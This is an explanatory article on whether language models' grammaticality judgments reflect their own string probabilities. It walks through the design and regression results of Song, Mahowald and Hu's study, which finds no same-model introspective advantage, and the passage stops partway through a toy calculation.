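# Do language models introspect on their own probabilities when they judge sentences?

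## What would it mean for a language model to introspect when it judges a sentence?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to assign probabilities to text. Researchers can find out which of two sentences a model favours by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, or by asking it which one is better. The model would be introspecting, in at least a thin sense, if its answer reported those probabilities, roughly as a person who says that a sentence sounds wrong is reporting a reaction to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model, and found that they do not.

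### The probability of a sentence

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "are" and 0.06 to "is" (the figures are invented) and spread the rest over "were", "have" and thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

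The same numbers yield a probability for a whole sentence, its string probability: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The product is usually minute, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write it, for a string *s* of *N* tokens, as

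log P(s) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

"The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" form what linguists call a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one targeted feature, with only one of them acceptable. The verb has to agree with the plural "keys", but the singular "cabinet" comes right before it, so the pair can show whether a model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun instead. The model's direct preference, ΔDirect, is the log probability of the first sentence minus that of the second. The first five words are the same in both, so their probabilities cancel out. With the invented figures, "are" is 5 times as probable as "is". If "on the desk" is also 1.25 times as probable after "are" as after "is", the first sentence is 6.25 times as probable as the second, and ΔDirect is the natural logarithm of 6.25,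 about 1.83. A negative value would mean that the sentence with "is" has the higher probability.

The pairing matters because probability is not grammaticality. Hu and colleagues treat every sentence as the expression of some message *m*, which the writer puts into words either according to the grammar (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all *m* and *g*

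An ungrammatical sentence can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more common. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about some unnamed man far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigned a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge". When two sentences express nearly the same message, as the two about the keys do, P(m) has little influence on the difference in probability, which then mostly reflects the error. In their English and Chinese data, differences in log probability within pairs also correlated with differences in how acceptable people had rated the sentences. This supports using ΔDirect to measure what a model has learned about grammar when the pairs are well matched,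 but it doesn't justify ranking unrelated sentences by their probability.

### Asking the model

The other route is a metalinguistic prompt, a question to the model about language. In one such prompt, Song and colleagues asked "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", listed the two sentences by number, and asked the model to respond with 1 or 2. The stated preference, ΔMeta, is the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. ΔMeta therefore also comes from next-token probabilities, but the model is now continuing a question about the keys instead of a sentence about them.

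Researchers can give this test to both base and instruction-tuned models. A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is then trained on requests and suitable responses, so it has had more practice at answering. A base model can still answer, because a prompt that ends in "My answer is" makes the answer the likely next token.

Many models favour a particular position in a list of options, regardless of which option is there. A model that always puts 0.8 on "1" and 0.2 on "2" would seem to strongly favour the sentence with "are" when it comes first. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out, an accuracy figure from such a model would measure this position bias rather than its grasp of grammar. The usual remedy is to ask again with the sentences swapped and average the two differences in log probability. Here the differences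 are +1.39 and −1.39, which average to zero, correctly showing that the model has no preference between the sentences.

### Why linguists rely on judgments

Many English speakers who think "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" sounds wrong could not state the rule it breaks. Linguists still treat their reaction as evidence about grammar. In *Judgment Data*, a handbook chapter on the method, Schütze and Sprouse describe an acceptability judgment as the report of a percept, comparable to a report of brightness or pain. On their account, speakers have no conscious access to the grammar in their heads, but they can report their reaction to a sentence. Because the grammar helps cause that reaction, linguists can use the report to make inferences about the grammar.

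Other kinds of evidence cannot replace speakers' judgments of sentences. If a sentence is missing from even a huge collection of texts, a linguist cannot tell whether it is ungrammatical in English or nobody has needed to write it yet. Recorded speech also contains slips that the speakers themselves would reject. Schütze and Sprouse also describe an experiment in which people with agrammatic aphasia, a language disorder, showed more knowledge of grammar when judging sentences than when doing other tasks.

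Schütze and Sprouse object to calling these judgments introspection because the word comes from a school of psychology that credited people with direct access to their own cognitive systems. Song and colleagues do call them introspection. Under either name, a judgment is evidence about a speaker's grammar only if that grammar helped produce the judgment. A beginner who has memorised the agreement rule from a textbook might also reject "is", but that would be evidence about the textbook rather than the beginner's grammar.

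Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English as well as any other model and still fail the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" Researchers still have reasons to question models as they question people. Models respond in fluent English, and experimenters can give them the same questionnaire they give people. Companies also hide the probabilities of most commercial models, so researchers can only study those models' judgments by asking questions. Song and colleagues add a reason from AI safety, which is that a model able to report on its internal states would be easier to interpret and rely on.

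### Introspection and privileged access

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Introspection* (2010), describes introspection as a means of learning about one's own current, or very recent, mental states. You can learn that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror, but few philosophers would call that introspection, and anyone else in the room could learn it the same way. Introspection in the ordinary philosophical sense gives you knowledge only of your own mind. This is the idea of privileged access, a way of knowing your own states that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

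People can sound as if they have such access when they do not. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson and their colleagues described shoppers who chose a pair of stockings and then explained their choice. The position of the stockings had influenced them, but they denied this when someone suggested it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's explanations of their own behaviour in such cases closely matched the guesses of outside observers. Nisbett's group inferred that people use the same mechanism to explain themselves as to guess about others, and that it relies on everyday theories about why people act as they do.

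Applying this definition to language models requires no view about consciousness. The state is a set of probabilities, and the report is an answer to a prompt. Privileged access would mean that a model's answers carry information about its own probabilities that neither a good general knowledge of English nor another model with much the same training would supply. Philosophers agree that introspection requires privileged access, though they disagree about what else it requires. Experimenters who can inspect a model's output layer can read its probabilities and compare them with its answers. Nisbett and Wilson could not check shoppers' explanations this way, because nobody can read motives directly from a shopper's brain.

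### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a model is asked about the keys and answers that the sentence with "are" is better. We can ask whether the answer is correct and whether it agrees with the model's probabilities. If it does agree, we can also ask whether that is because the computation behind the answer drew on whatever makes "are" more probable than "is" when the model generates text.

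Whether a model's answer is correct is a separate question from whether it agrees with the model's probabilities. If the singular "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet" has shifted the probabilities towards "is", the model can answer "are" and be correct while contradicting its probabilities, or answer "is" and be wrong while agreeing with them. Answers and probabilities will also often agree simply because both are accurate. If each favours the right sentence in 90% of pairs and their errors are independent, they will agree in 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even though their only connection is that both track English grammar.

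It is harder to tell whether a model consults its probabilities or merely gives answers that agree with them, because its training text can teach it the same verdict in two ways. The text contains many ordinary sentences in which a plural subject takes a plural verb, and these raise the probability of "are". It also contains grammar guides and answers to learners' questions, which explain that the verb agrees with "keys" and not with "cabinet". A model could get its probabilities from the ordinary sentences and its answers from the grammar guides. Its answers would then be correct and agree with its probabilities, even though it never consulted those probabilities.

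### The comparison by Hu and Levy

Later work builds on an experiment by Hu and Levy (2023), reported in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Some linguists had begun to draw large conclusions from prompts alone. Roni Katzir, for example, had argued from ChatGPT's comparison of two English sentences that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Hu and Levy wanted to know whether such answers match what a model's probabilities show. One can give a model the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. One can also put the same fragment inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and read off the probabilities of the same two words as answers. A model that performed the second task perfectly would produce identical probabilities in both cases,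 but a real model may not.

They tested six models, three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing between a plausible and an implausible last word, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview";
- judging sentences one at a time;
- choosing between the two sentences of a minimal pair.

In each task, they compared the direct measurement with three wordings of a metalinguistic prompt. The direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Models that performed above chance did better when the prompt showed them both sentences of a pair than when it showed them one. Direct and stated preferences correlated strongly for some tasks and wordings, but the correlation was weaker for those less like plain next-word prediction.

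Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the relevant grammatical generalisation. They suggested that the distinction in linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion) might apply to models, with string probabilities corresponding to competence and answers to prompts to performance. They acknowledged that their evidence was limited because they tested few models, used three wordings, and included no worked examples in the prompts. In a preliminary trial with Mandarin minimal pairs, prompting did better than direct measurement, the reverse of their main result, with GPT-3.5 reaching an accuracy of about 0.8 when prompted and 0.6 when measured directly.

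The advantage of direct measurement has since shrunk as models have grown, and in some cases it has disappeared. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models on the placement of emphasis, as in "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY", where the context determines which version fits. String probabilities beat chance in every model and beat prompting in the small ones. In several of the larger models, a forced choice between the two sentences was much more accurate than string probabilities, with a top score of 95.3%. These results measure correctness, and Pasternak leaves open whether introspection plays any part in the judgments.

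Hu and Levy's correlations show that the models' answers did not faithfully reproduce their probabilities, but they cannot show whether the models consulted those probabilities when answering. A model might use its probabilities but handle the question badly, which would weaken the correlation. The correlation might also be strong only because the same training text shaped both the answers and the probabilities. Hu and Levy compared each model's answers only with that model's own probabilities. Testing whether the answers reflect anything specific to the model that gave them also requires comparing them with the probabilities of a different model, preferably a nearly identical one.

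## How can a test tell self-access from similarity between models?

Song and colleagues compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model in their set. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a closely related model's. But related models resemble each other, so one model's answers can match another's probabilities without any consulting, and most of the study's design is meant to deal with this problem.

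### From a sentence pair to two numbers

The main experiment used 1,048 minimal pairs. 670 came from BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs sorted by grammatical construction, and included ten for each construction. The other 378 came from example sentences in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* that native speakers had judged in earlier research. Song and colleagues kept only the *Linguistic Inquiry* pairs that differ in a single word. A second experiment replaced the sentence pairs with pairs of words that might end a sentence.

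They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All are open models, because the test requires access to probabilities that companies hide in most commercial models. None had extra training in predicting itself.

If S₁ is the grammatical sentence of a pair and S₂ the ungrammatical one, the direct preference is:

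ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

In the word-prediction experiment, the two candidates are words, w₁ and w₂, that could follow the same beginning, C:

ΔDirect = log P(w₁ | C) − log P(w₂ | C)

For the stated preference, prompt p₁ lists S₁ as option 1 and prompt p₂ lists it as option 2, and ΔMeta is the average of the two differences in log probability:

ΔMeta = ½ [ (log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)) ]

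Suppose a model sees the two sentences about the keys, with the "are" sentence listed first. It assigns a log probability of −0.2 to "1" and −1.8 to "2", a difference of 1.6 in favour of "are". With the order reversed, it assigns −0.5 to "2", which now stands for "are", and −1.0 to "1", a difference of 0.5. ΔMeta is the average of the two differences, (1.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.05.

The model prefers "are" in both orders, but position bias adds 0.55 to the measured preference when "are" comes first (1.05 + 0.55 = 1.6) and subtracts 0.55 when it comes second (1.05 − 0.55 = 0.5). Averaging the two orders cancels the bias and leaves 1.05.

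The sign of ΔMeta shows which answer a model chooses, and the size of ΔMeta shows how strongly the model prefers it. A model that assigns 0.55 to an answer makes the same choice as one that assigns 0.99, but with a much weaker preference. Two models that both know English are most likely to differ in the strength of their preferences.

### The questions

Song and colleagues worded the grammar question in eight ways. Five of the prompts showed both sentences and asked for a choice:

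- "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"
- "Which sentence is grammatically correct?"
- "Which sentence is more acceptable?"
- "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?"
- "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?"

The other three prompts showed one sentence at a time and asked whether it was grammatical, whether it was acceptable, or whether the model would produce it, with 1 for yes and 2 for no. The preference comes from comparing how strongly the model favours "yes" for each sentence. Suppose the log probability of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 2.0 for the sentence with "are" and by 0.7 for the sentence with "is". The model judges both sentences grammatical but favours the one with "are" by 1.3. A general bias toward "yes" would raise both figures equally, so it would not change the difference between them. Song and colleagues again ran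 a second version with the meanings of 1 and 2 swapped.

All eight prompts ended with the words "My answer is". Other researchers had found that the most probable first token of a reply can indicate a different answer from the one the model goes on to write, for instance when the reply opens with a pleasantry. The added words encourage the model to give the number immediately. Instruction-tuned models received the questions in their usual chat format.

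The questions about producing a sentence come closest to asking for the model's own probabilities. A sentence's string probability is the probability that the model will generate it, so the correct answer to "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" depends on the model. "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" is a question about English and can have a different answer. Under strict grammar rules, "Whom did you see?" is preferred to "Who did you see?", but a model trained on ordinary writing may well assign the version with "who" a higher probability. A model with access to its probabilities could then name "whom" as correct and "who" as the one it would produce.

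A model could also get the production question right without such access. Its training text contains plenty of information about how people write and some about how language models write, so the model could guess that a language model would produce "who".

Song and colleagues used six prompts in the word-prediction experiment. Two asked about complete sentences and two about the last word alone. In each pair, one prompt asked which option was better and the other asked which the model was more likely to produce. The remaining two asked which word was most likely to come next, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two words themselves as answers, much as Hu and Levy had done. In their main analysis, Song and colleagues averaged the results over the wordings, which would dilute an effect that appeared only when the prompt asked what the model was more likely to produce.

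### Why accuracy and agreement are not enough

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers match linguists' verdicts, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model has access to its own probabilities. Agreement between the model's answers and its probabilities seems more relevant, but it can arise without such access if both match the linguists' verdicts. For the same reason, model A's answers can agree just as easily with the probabilities of a different model, B.

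Accuracy is still useful as a preliminary check. A model that cannot handle the question will give answers that match no model's probabilities, and those answers would reveal little about whether it has self-access. Besides knowing the grammar, the model has to understand the question and reply in the required form. For this reason, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared direct measurement with prompting on both grammar and word prediction. As the title indicates, these extra demands can hide what a small model knows. Song and colleagues therefore confirmed that their models answered the grammar questions better than chance before they looked for introspection.

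They also excluded the easiest pairs from the main analysis, keeping the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest. When every model prefers the same sentence, both in its probabilities and in its answers when asked, a model can hardly match itself better than it matches the others.

To compare strengths of preference as well as choices, Song and colleagues used Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other along a straight line. The judgment–probability correlation for models A and B is *r* between A's stated preferences and B's direct preferences across all the pairs of sentences:

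r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B)

B can be the same model as A. The measure tests whether A states unusually strong preferences on the same pairs where B has unusually strong preferences. The preferences need not be equal in size, since B's come from the probabilities of entire sentences and A's from the probabilities of two short answers.

Correlation is a much more demanding standard than agreement. Suppose a model's direct preferences for three sentence pairs are 1, 2 and 3, and its stated preferences are 2, 1 and 2. Every number is positive, so the model favours the grammatical sentence each time by both measures. Accuracy and agreement are both 100%, but the correlation is zero because the stated preferences show no overall tendency to rise or fall as the direct preferences increase.

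Even a high correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own direct preferences would not establish self-access. Suppose model A's stated preferences correlate at 0.60 with its own direct preferences and at 0.58 with those of model B, which was trained on nearly the same text. A cannot consult B's probabilities, so the 0.58 must come from something the two models share, and that could also account for nearly all of the 0.60.

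Such a correlation could arise from similar training. English writers use both "none of them is" and "none of them are", and style guides disagree about which is right. Two models, A and B, trained on this writing would both have weak direct preferences between the two versions, and both might give uncertain answers when asked. They would both strongly prefer "the keys are" to "the keys is" and give firm answers. A's answers would then track B's probabilities fairly well across the sentences, and more closely the more alike the two models' training had been.

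No model resembles A more than A does, so A's answers should predict A's probabilities best even if A has no self-access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this literature in a related way. It holds that a model predicts itself better than other models predict it because it can use its own learned abstractions, and that this does not show any explicit awareness of its own processing. An advantage at self-prediction, such as the one Binder and colleagues (2024) reported in *Looking Inward*, could therefore come from similarity alone. Song and colleagues looked for a same-model effect, an advantage larger than similarity would predict.

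### Two measures of similarity

To say how large an advantage similarity predicts, one first has to measure similarity. Song and colleagues did this in two ways. One sorts pairs of models by kinship, from most to least alike:

- **Self:** A and B are the same model.
- **Seed variant:** A and B are versions of one model that differ only in a random element of training.
- **Base/instruct:** one is the base version of a model and the other is its instruction-tuned version.
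- **Same family:** A and B belong to the same family but are more distantly related, such as the Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.
- **Other:** A and B share none of these ties, as with a large Llama model and a small Qwen model.

Each pair of models goes into only one class, so two seed variants of an OLMo model do not also count as a same-family pair.

Seed variants matter most to the argument. If A's answers match A's probabilities better than those of a distant model, many differences between the models could explain it, such as training text or size. The more closely B resembles A, the fewer of these explanations remain, and the stronger an advantage for A would be as evidence of privileged access. OLMo was the only family in the set with such variants, because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish the intermediate products of training along with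 the finished models.

Song and colleagues used OLMo models of two sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters. At each size, they used three variants that had received the same data in different orders, plus a final model made by averaging. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a matching procedure. The developers trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 3.9 trillion tokens. They then continued from that point three separate times, on 50 billion tokens in a different random order each time, and averaged the parameters of the three results. If these are the variants in the test, they shared about 99% of their training.

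Kinship is easy to establish but crude. Two companies may train their models on much the same web pages, and those models could turn out more alike than a small and a large model from a single company. The other measure of similarity therefore ignores where the models came from and compares their behaviour:

Similarity(A, B) = r(ΔDirect_A, ΔDirect_B)

This measure is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences across the sentence pairs. It is always 1 for a model paired with itself. It uses no prompts, so it cannot be high merely because two models interpret a question in the same way. In the grammar experiment, the two measures largely agreed. Direct preferences were significantly less correlated than in self pairs for every class of model pair except seed variants.

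For some internal states, an experimenter can hold similarity fixed instead of measuring it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes such a test for temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less random. In one condition, a model generates a sentence and then judges the temperature at which it did so. In another, the same model sees only the prompt and the finished sentence and infers the temperature from them. In a third, a different model does the inferring. If the first model judges the temperature better after generating a sentence than after only reading one, similarity can't be the reason, because the same model did both. This control isn't possible for preferences between sentences, because a model has the same preferences whenever it is asked.

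### Three possible outcomes

Pairing each of the 21 models' answers with each model's probabilities gives 441 combinations, 21 of which pair a model with itself. Song and colleagues describe three patterns the correlations could form. The invented figures below illustrate these patterns for model A paired with itself, with a very similar model (whose direct preferences correlate with A's at 0.95), and with a less similar one (0.60).

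| Outcome | Self (similarity 1.00) | Near-twin (0.95) | Stranger (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative judgments | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Informative judgments without self-access | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Introspection | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

If judgments are uninformative, the correlation does not depend on how similar the models are. Judgments could be uninformative if the models misinterpreted the questions and answered at random.

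If A's judgments are informative but involve no self-access, the correlation between A's answers and a model's probabilities rises with that model's similarity to A. In the table, the correlation is always a quarter of the similarity, after rounding. A's answers predict A's own probabilities best, but only by the margin expected from the trend among the other models. The correlation is 0.25 for A and 0.24 for its near-twin because the two models differ slightly.

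Introspection would put the self pairs above that trend. In the table, A's answers predict the near-twin and the stranger as well as before, but predict A much better. The answers would have to track the small part of A's preferences that the near-twin doesn't share, because a noisy reading of A's own probabilities would predict the near-twin almost as well as it predicts A.

### The regression

Real correlations scatter too much for anyone to read the pattern off a table, so Song and colleagues used linear regression, which finds the formula of a given form that best fits the data. Theirs predicts the judgment–probability correlation from both measures of similarity:

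r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B) = β₀ + β₁ · r(ΔDirect_A, ΔDirect_B) + β_class + error

β₁ is the amount by which the correlation rises as two models' direct preferences become more alike. β_class is a separate adjustment for each class of kinship. Self is the baseline, which means that its adjustment is fixed at zero and the coefficients of the other four classes show how far they depart from it, once the formula has allowed for similarity in direct preferences.

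Suppose β₁ is 0.25 for the table's row on informative judgments without self-access. The formula has to give 0.25 for self pairs, where similarity is 1, so β₀ is zero. It then predicts 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24 for the near-twin and 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 for the stranger. Both predictions match the table without any adjustment for class, so the class coefficients are about zero.

In the row for introspection, the value for self pairs is 0.40. With β₁ still at 0.25, β₀ must be 0.15. But β₀ applies to every pair of models, so without the class coefficients the formula would give 0.39 for the near-twin and 0.30 for the stranger, when the actual figures are 0.24 and 0.15. Each class coefficient must therefore be −0.15. Introspection should make these coefficients negative because the baseline includes the benefit of self-access, which must be subtracted for every pair that lacks it. A positive coefficient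 would mean that models in that class match A's answers better, relative to their similarity, than A does itself.

Song and colleagues also ran a simpler regression on kinship alone, without the term for similarity in direct preferences. In that regression, the coefficient for "other" should be negative whether or not models introspect, because unrelated models are less alike. Comparing self with seed variants is more informative, because they are so close that similarity can explain very little of any gap between them.

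Song and colleagues also analysed the OLMo models on their own. This formula has a single variable, which is 1 when the answers and the probabilities come from the same model and 0 when they come from two different OLMo models. Because the baseline is now pairs of different models, the expected sign reverses, and self-access would appear as a positive coefficient.

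## Do grammaticality judgments predict the model's own probabilities best?

In the grammar experiment, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of the models most closely related to it. All the matches were weak, although most of the answers were correct. Song and colleagues conclude that models have real knowledge of grammar that they can state when asked, and that this knowledge is distinct from whatever determines their probabilities. Their results are stronger evidence that models have this knowledge and can state it than that it is separate from what determines their probabilities.

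### The sentences and the models

The 670 pairs from BLiMP cover 67 grammatical constructions. BLiMP's sentences were generated from templates, so some are grammatical but describe unlikely events. Linguists devised the 378 pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* to argue for or against a theory, and two later studies drew pairs at random from the journal and had native speakers rate each sentence on a seven-point scale.

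Sentence pairs from a journal are often poorly matched. Hu and colleagues cite one that pairs a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". A difference in probability between those two would have as much to do with subject matter as with grammar. Song and colleagues exclude such pairs by requiring that the sentences differ in only one word, but this also excludes most of the material. Hu and colleagues list 1,883 pairs from the same two studies, about five times as many as Song and colleagues used.

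All 21 models date from 2024. The study tested both base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models, only base versions of OLMo models, and only the instruction-tuned version of the single Mistral model.

### Small models do better by probability, large ones by prompting

Every model passed the preliminary check on accuracy, scoring above chance both by the direct method and with each of the eight prompts.

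Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when Song and colleagues compared string probabilities. Models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when asked. To test whether this reversal was more than chance, Song and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the odds of a correct choice, here from the model's size and the method used. The term that lets the effect of size differ between the two methods came out at 0.22, and it was highly significant. ("Significant" means that a coefficient so far from zero would rarely turn up by chance if the true value were zero.)

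If the formula takes model size in billions of parameters, predicted accuracy rises from 84% for the smallest model to 86% for the largest with the direct method, and from 76% to 93% with prompting. Each doubling in size raises the predicted odds of a correct choice by about 2% with the direct method and about 19% with prompting. The two predicted curves cross near 14 billion parameters, so 70 billion is better understood as a dividing line between two groups of models than as the size at which prompting overtakes the direct method.

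The small gain by the direct method suggests that even the smallest models had learned most of the grammar in these sentences. Larger models improved mainly at answering questions about it. This fits Hu and Frank's argument that the extra demands of answering a question hide what small models know. It also means that a large model's answers can be better evidence about English grammar than its probabilities are, which would be odd if the answers merely reflected the probabilities.

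### Two accurate methods with little in common

Two methods that are both usually right will often agree by chance. Song and colleagues therefore measured the consistency between a model's answers and its probabilities with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of pairs on which the two methods favour the same sentence, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the methods always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Across models and prompts, kappa was around 0.25.

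Suppose each method is right on 850 of 1,000 pairs (the figures are invented). Unrelated methods would still agree on 745 of them, since 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. With a kappa of 0.25, the methods would agree on about 809 pairs, or 81%, which is only 64 pairs more than chance would produce.

The connection is clearer in the errors. Each method is wrong on 150 pairs. If the methods were unrelated, they would share 22 or 23 of those errors, but with a kappa of 0.25 they share about 54. So the model's answers are wrong more often when its probabilities are wrong. Yet in 96 of the 150 pairs where its probabilities favour the ungrammatical sentence, or nearly two thirds, the model names the grammatical one when asked.

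A model that looked up its preference and reported it would have a much higher kappa. With a kappa of 0.25, the model could still be introspecting in a weaker sense: its answers might predict its own probabilities poorly, but other models' probabilities even less well. Kappa within a single model cannot show whether they do.

### How well answers track probabilities

To compare models, Song and colleagues used only the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed. *Masked by Consensus*, a related study by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, suggests why easy items can conceal an advantage. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, each using the internal activity of either that model or a different one. On a standard set of questions, using the model's own activity gave no advantage, and they suspected this was because the models often succeeded and failed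 on the same questions.

On the 294 disputed pairs, no correlation between judgments and probabilities exceeded 0.25, whichever model supplied each. At a correlation of 0.25, a straight line based on one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). How strongly a model prefers one sentence when asked is therefore a very weak predictor of how much more probable it makes that sentence.

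Song and colleagues first compared model pairs by how closely the models were related, without controlling for how similar their direct preferences were. Models paired with themselves did not score significantly differently from pairs of seed variants, base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, or more distant members of the same family. Only pairs of unrelated models scored lower, by 0.03 on average, and their less similar preferences alone could explain that difference.

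When two models had more similar direct preferences, one model's answers tended to match the other's probabilities better. Across all combinations of models, this similarity had a correlation of 0.32 with the judgment–probability correlation, so the answers carried some information.

### The coefficients

The main regression uses self pairs as the baseline, so if models introspect, the coefficients for the other classes should be negative. The table gives the results for the disputed pairs and for three further analyses. An asterisk marks significance at the 1% level. The last row gives the average correlation for self pairs, β₀ + β₁, calculated from the published coefficients.

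| | All models, 294 pairs | All models, 1,048 pairs | Large models, 294 pairs | Large models, 1,048 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (β₁) | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Seed variant | 0.004 | −0.017 | none | none |
| Base/instruct | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Same family | 0.052* | 0.040* | −0.021 | 0.019 |
| Other | 0.050* | 0.050* | −0.015 | −0.009 |
| Average for self pairs | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

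The similarity coefficient is 0.10, so among pairs of models in the same kinship class, an increase in similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the predicted correlation between judgments and probabilities by only 0.04.

The coefficients for seed variants and for base/instruct pairs are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. After adjusting for similarity between models, a model's answers predict its own probabilities no better than they predict a near-copy's.

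The coefficients for "same family" and "other" are about +0.05, whereas introspection predicts negative ones. The coefficient for unrelated models is positive even though their matches are on average 0.03 below those of self pairs. Given how much less alike the models are, the slope of 0.10 would put their matches about 0.08 below, and the coefficient is the 0.05 difference. By the same formula, A's answers would predict an unrelated model as well as they predict A once the two models' direct preferences correlated at about 0.5.

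The positive coefficients for the more distant classes show that self pairs have no visible bonus, but they are too weak as evidence to show that models report other models' probabilities better than their own. Song and colleagues observe that the link between similarity and matching comes largely from the dissimilar models. Perhaps a closer resemblance stops helping once two models are fairly alike. A straight line fitted to pairs of different models would then predict too high a value for a model paired with itself, which would make the coefficients for the more distant classes positive.

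Size may also have affected these coefficients, because the formula contains no term for it. In a separate regression on the disputed pairs, Song and colleagues found that answers and probabilities matched best when both came from large models. That regression, which again measures size in billions of parameters, predicts a correlation of about 0.20 when the largest model supplies both, and about 0.10 or slightly less when the smallest model supplies either. The large Mistral model and the largest Llama model may therefore each predict the other better than it predicts a small model from its own family, even though the two are unrelated by the kinship measure.

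### All the pairs, and only the large models

Dropping the easy pairs could have affected the results, so Song and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 1,048 pairs. The correlations became much larger, with the average for a model paired with itself rising from 0.13 to 0.38. The ceiling of 0.25 therefore applies only to the disputed pairs. One likely reason for the increase is that the full set includes many obvious contrasts, on which every model has a strong preference by both methods, as well as subtle ones, on which every model's preference is weak. That wider range tends to raise the correlation between the two methods.

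Whatever raised the correlation for self pairs also raised it for the other models, so the pattern across models hardly changed. The similarity coefficient doubled to 0.20, and the coefficients for "same family" and "other" were again positive and significant. The coefficient for seed variants became slightly negative (−0.017), the direction expected under introspection, but was not significant.

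On the full set, larger models also gave answers that better matched all the models' probabilities, while the size of the model supplying the probabilities had no significant effect. We would expect this if larger models were better at answering questions about English. If they were better at consulting their own probabilities, the match should have improved for those probabilities in particular.

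Introspection might still emerge only in large models, and averaging them with small ones could hide it. Song and colleagues therefore reran the regression on the models with at least 70 billion parameters. No class differed significantly from self in either set of sentences. For the disputed pairs, the coefficients for "same family" and "other" turned negative, at −0.021 and −0.015, so the reversed sign in the main analysis does not hold for large models.

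This check is weaker than the main analysis. The paper lists at most eight models this large, none with a seed variant. The similarity coefficient is no longer significant among them, so there is no clear evidence here that even similarity between models improves the match. The large models showed no sign of introspection, but this check could more easily have missed a small same-model effect than the analysis of the full set.

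### Accurate answers without a same-model effect

It may seem strange that a model's answers can be mostly correct, carry information about probabilities, and still say nothing special about the model that gave them. A toy calculation shows that these findings fit together. Suppose model A's direct preference on each pair is the sum of three independent parts:

ΔDirect_A = G + F + e_A

G is the strength of the grammatical contrast, which all competent models learn. F is the effect of everything else about the sentences that the models have learned in common, such as how frequent the differing words are. The last part, e_A, is peculiar to A. Suppose also that A's answers depend on the grammatical contrast plus some noise, u_A, that has nothing to do with its probabilities:

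ΔMeta_A = G + u_A

Let the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies from pair to pair, be 8 for F and 1 for each of the others. The correlation between A's answers and A's probabilities is then

r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_A) = 1 / √(2 × 10) ≈ 0.22

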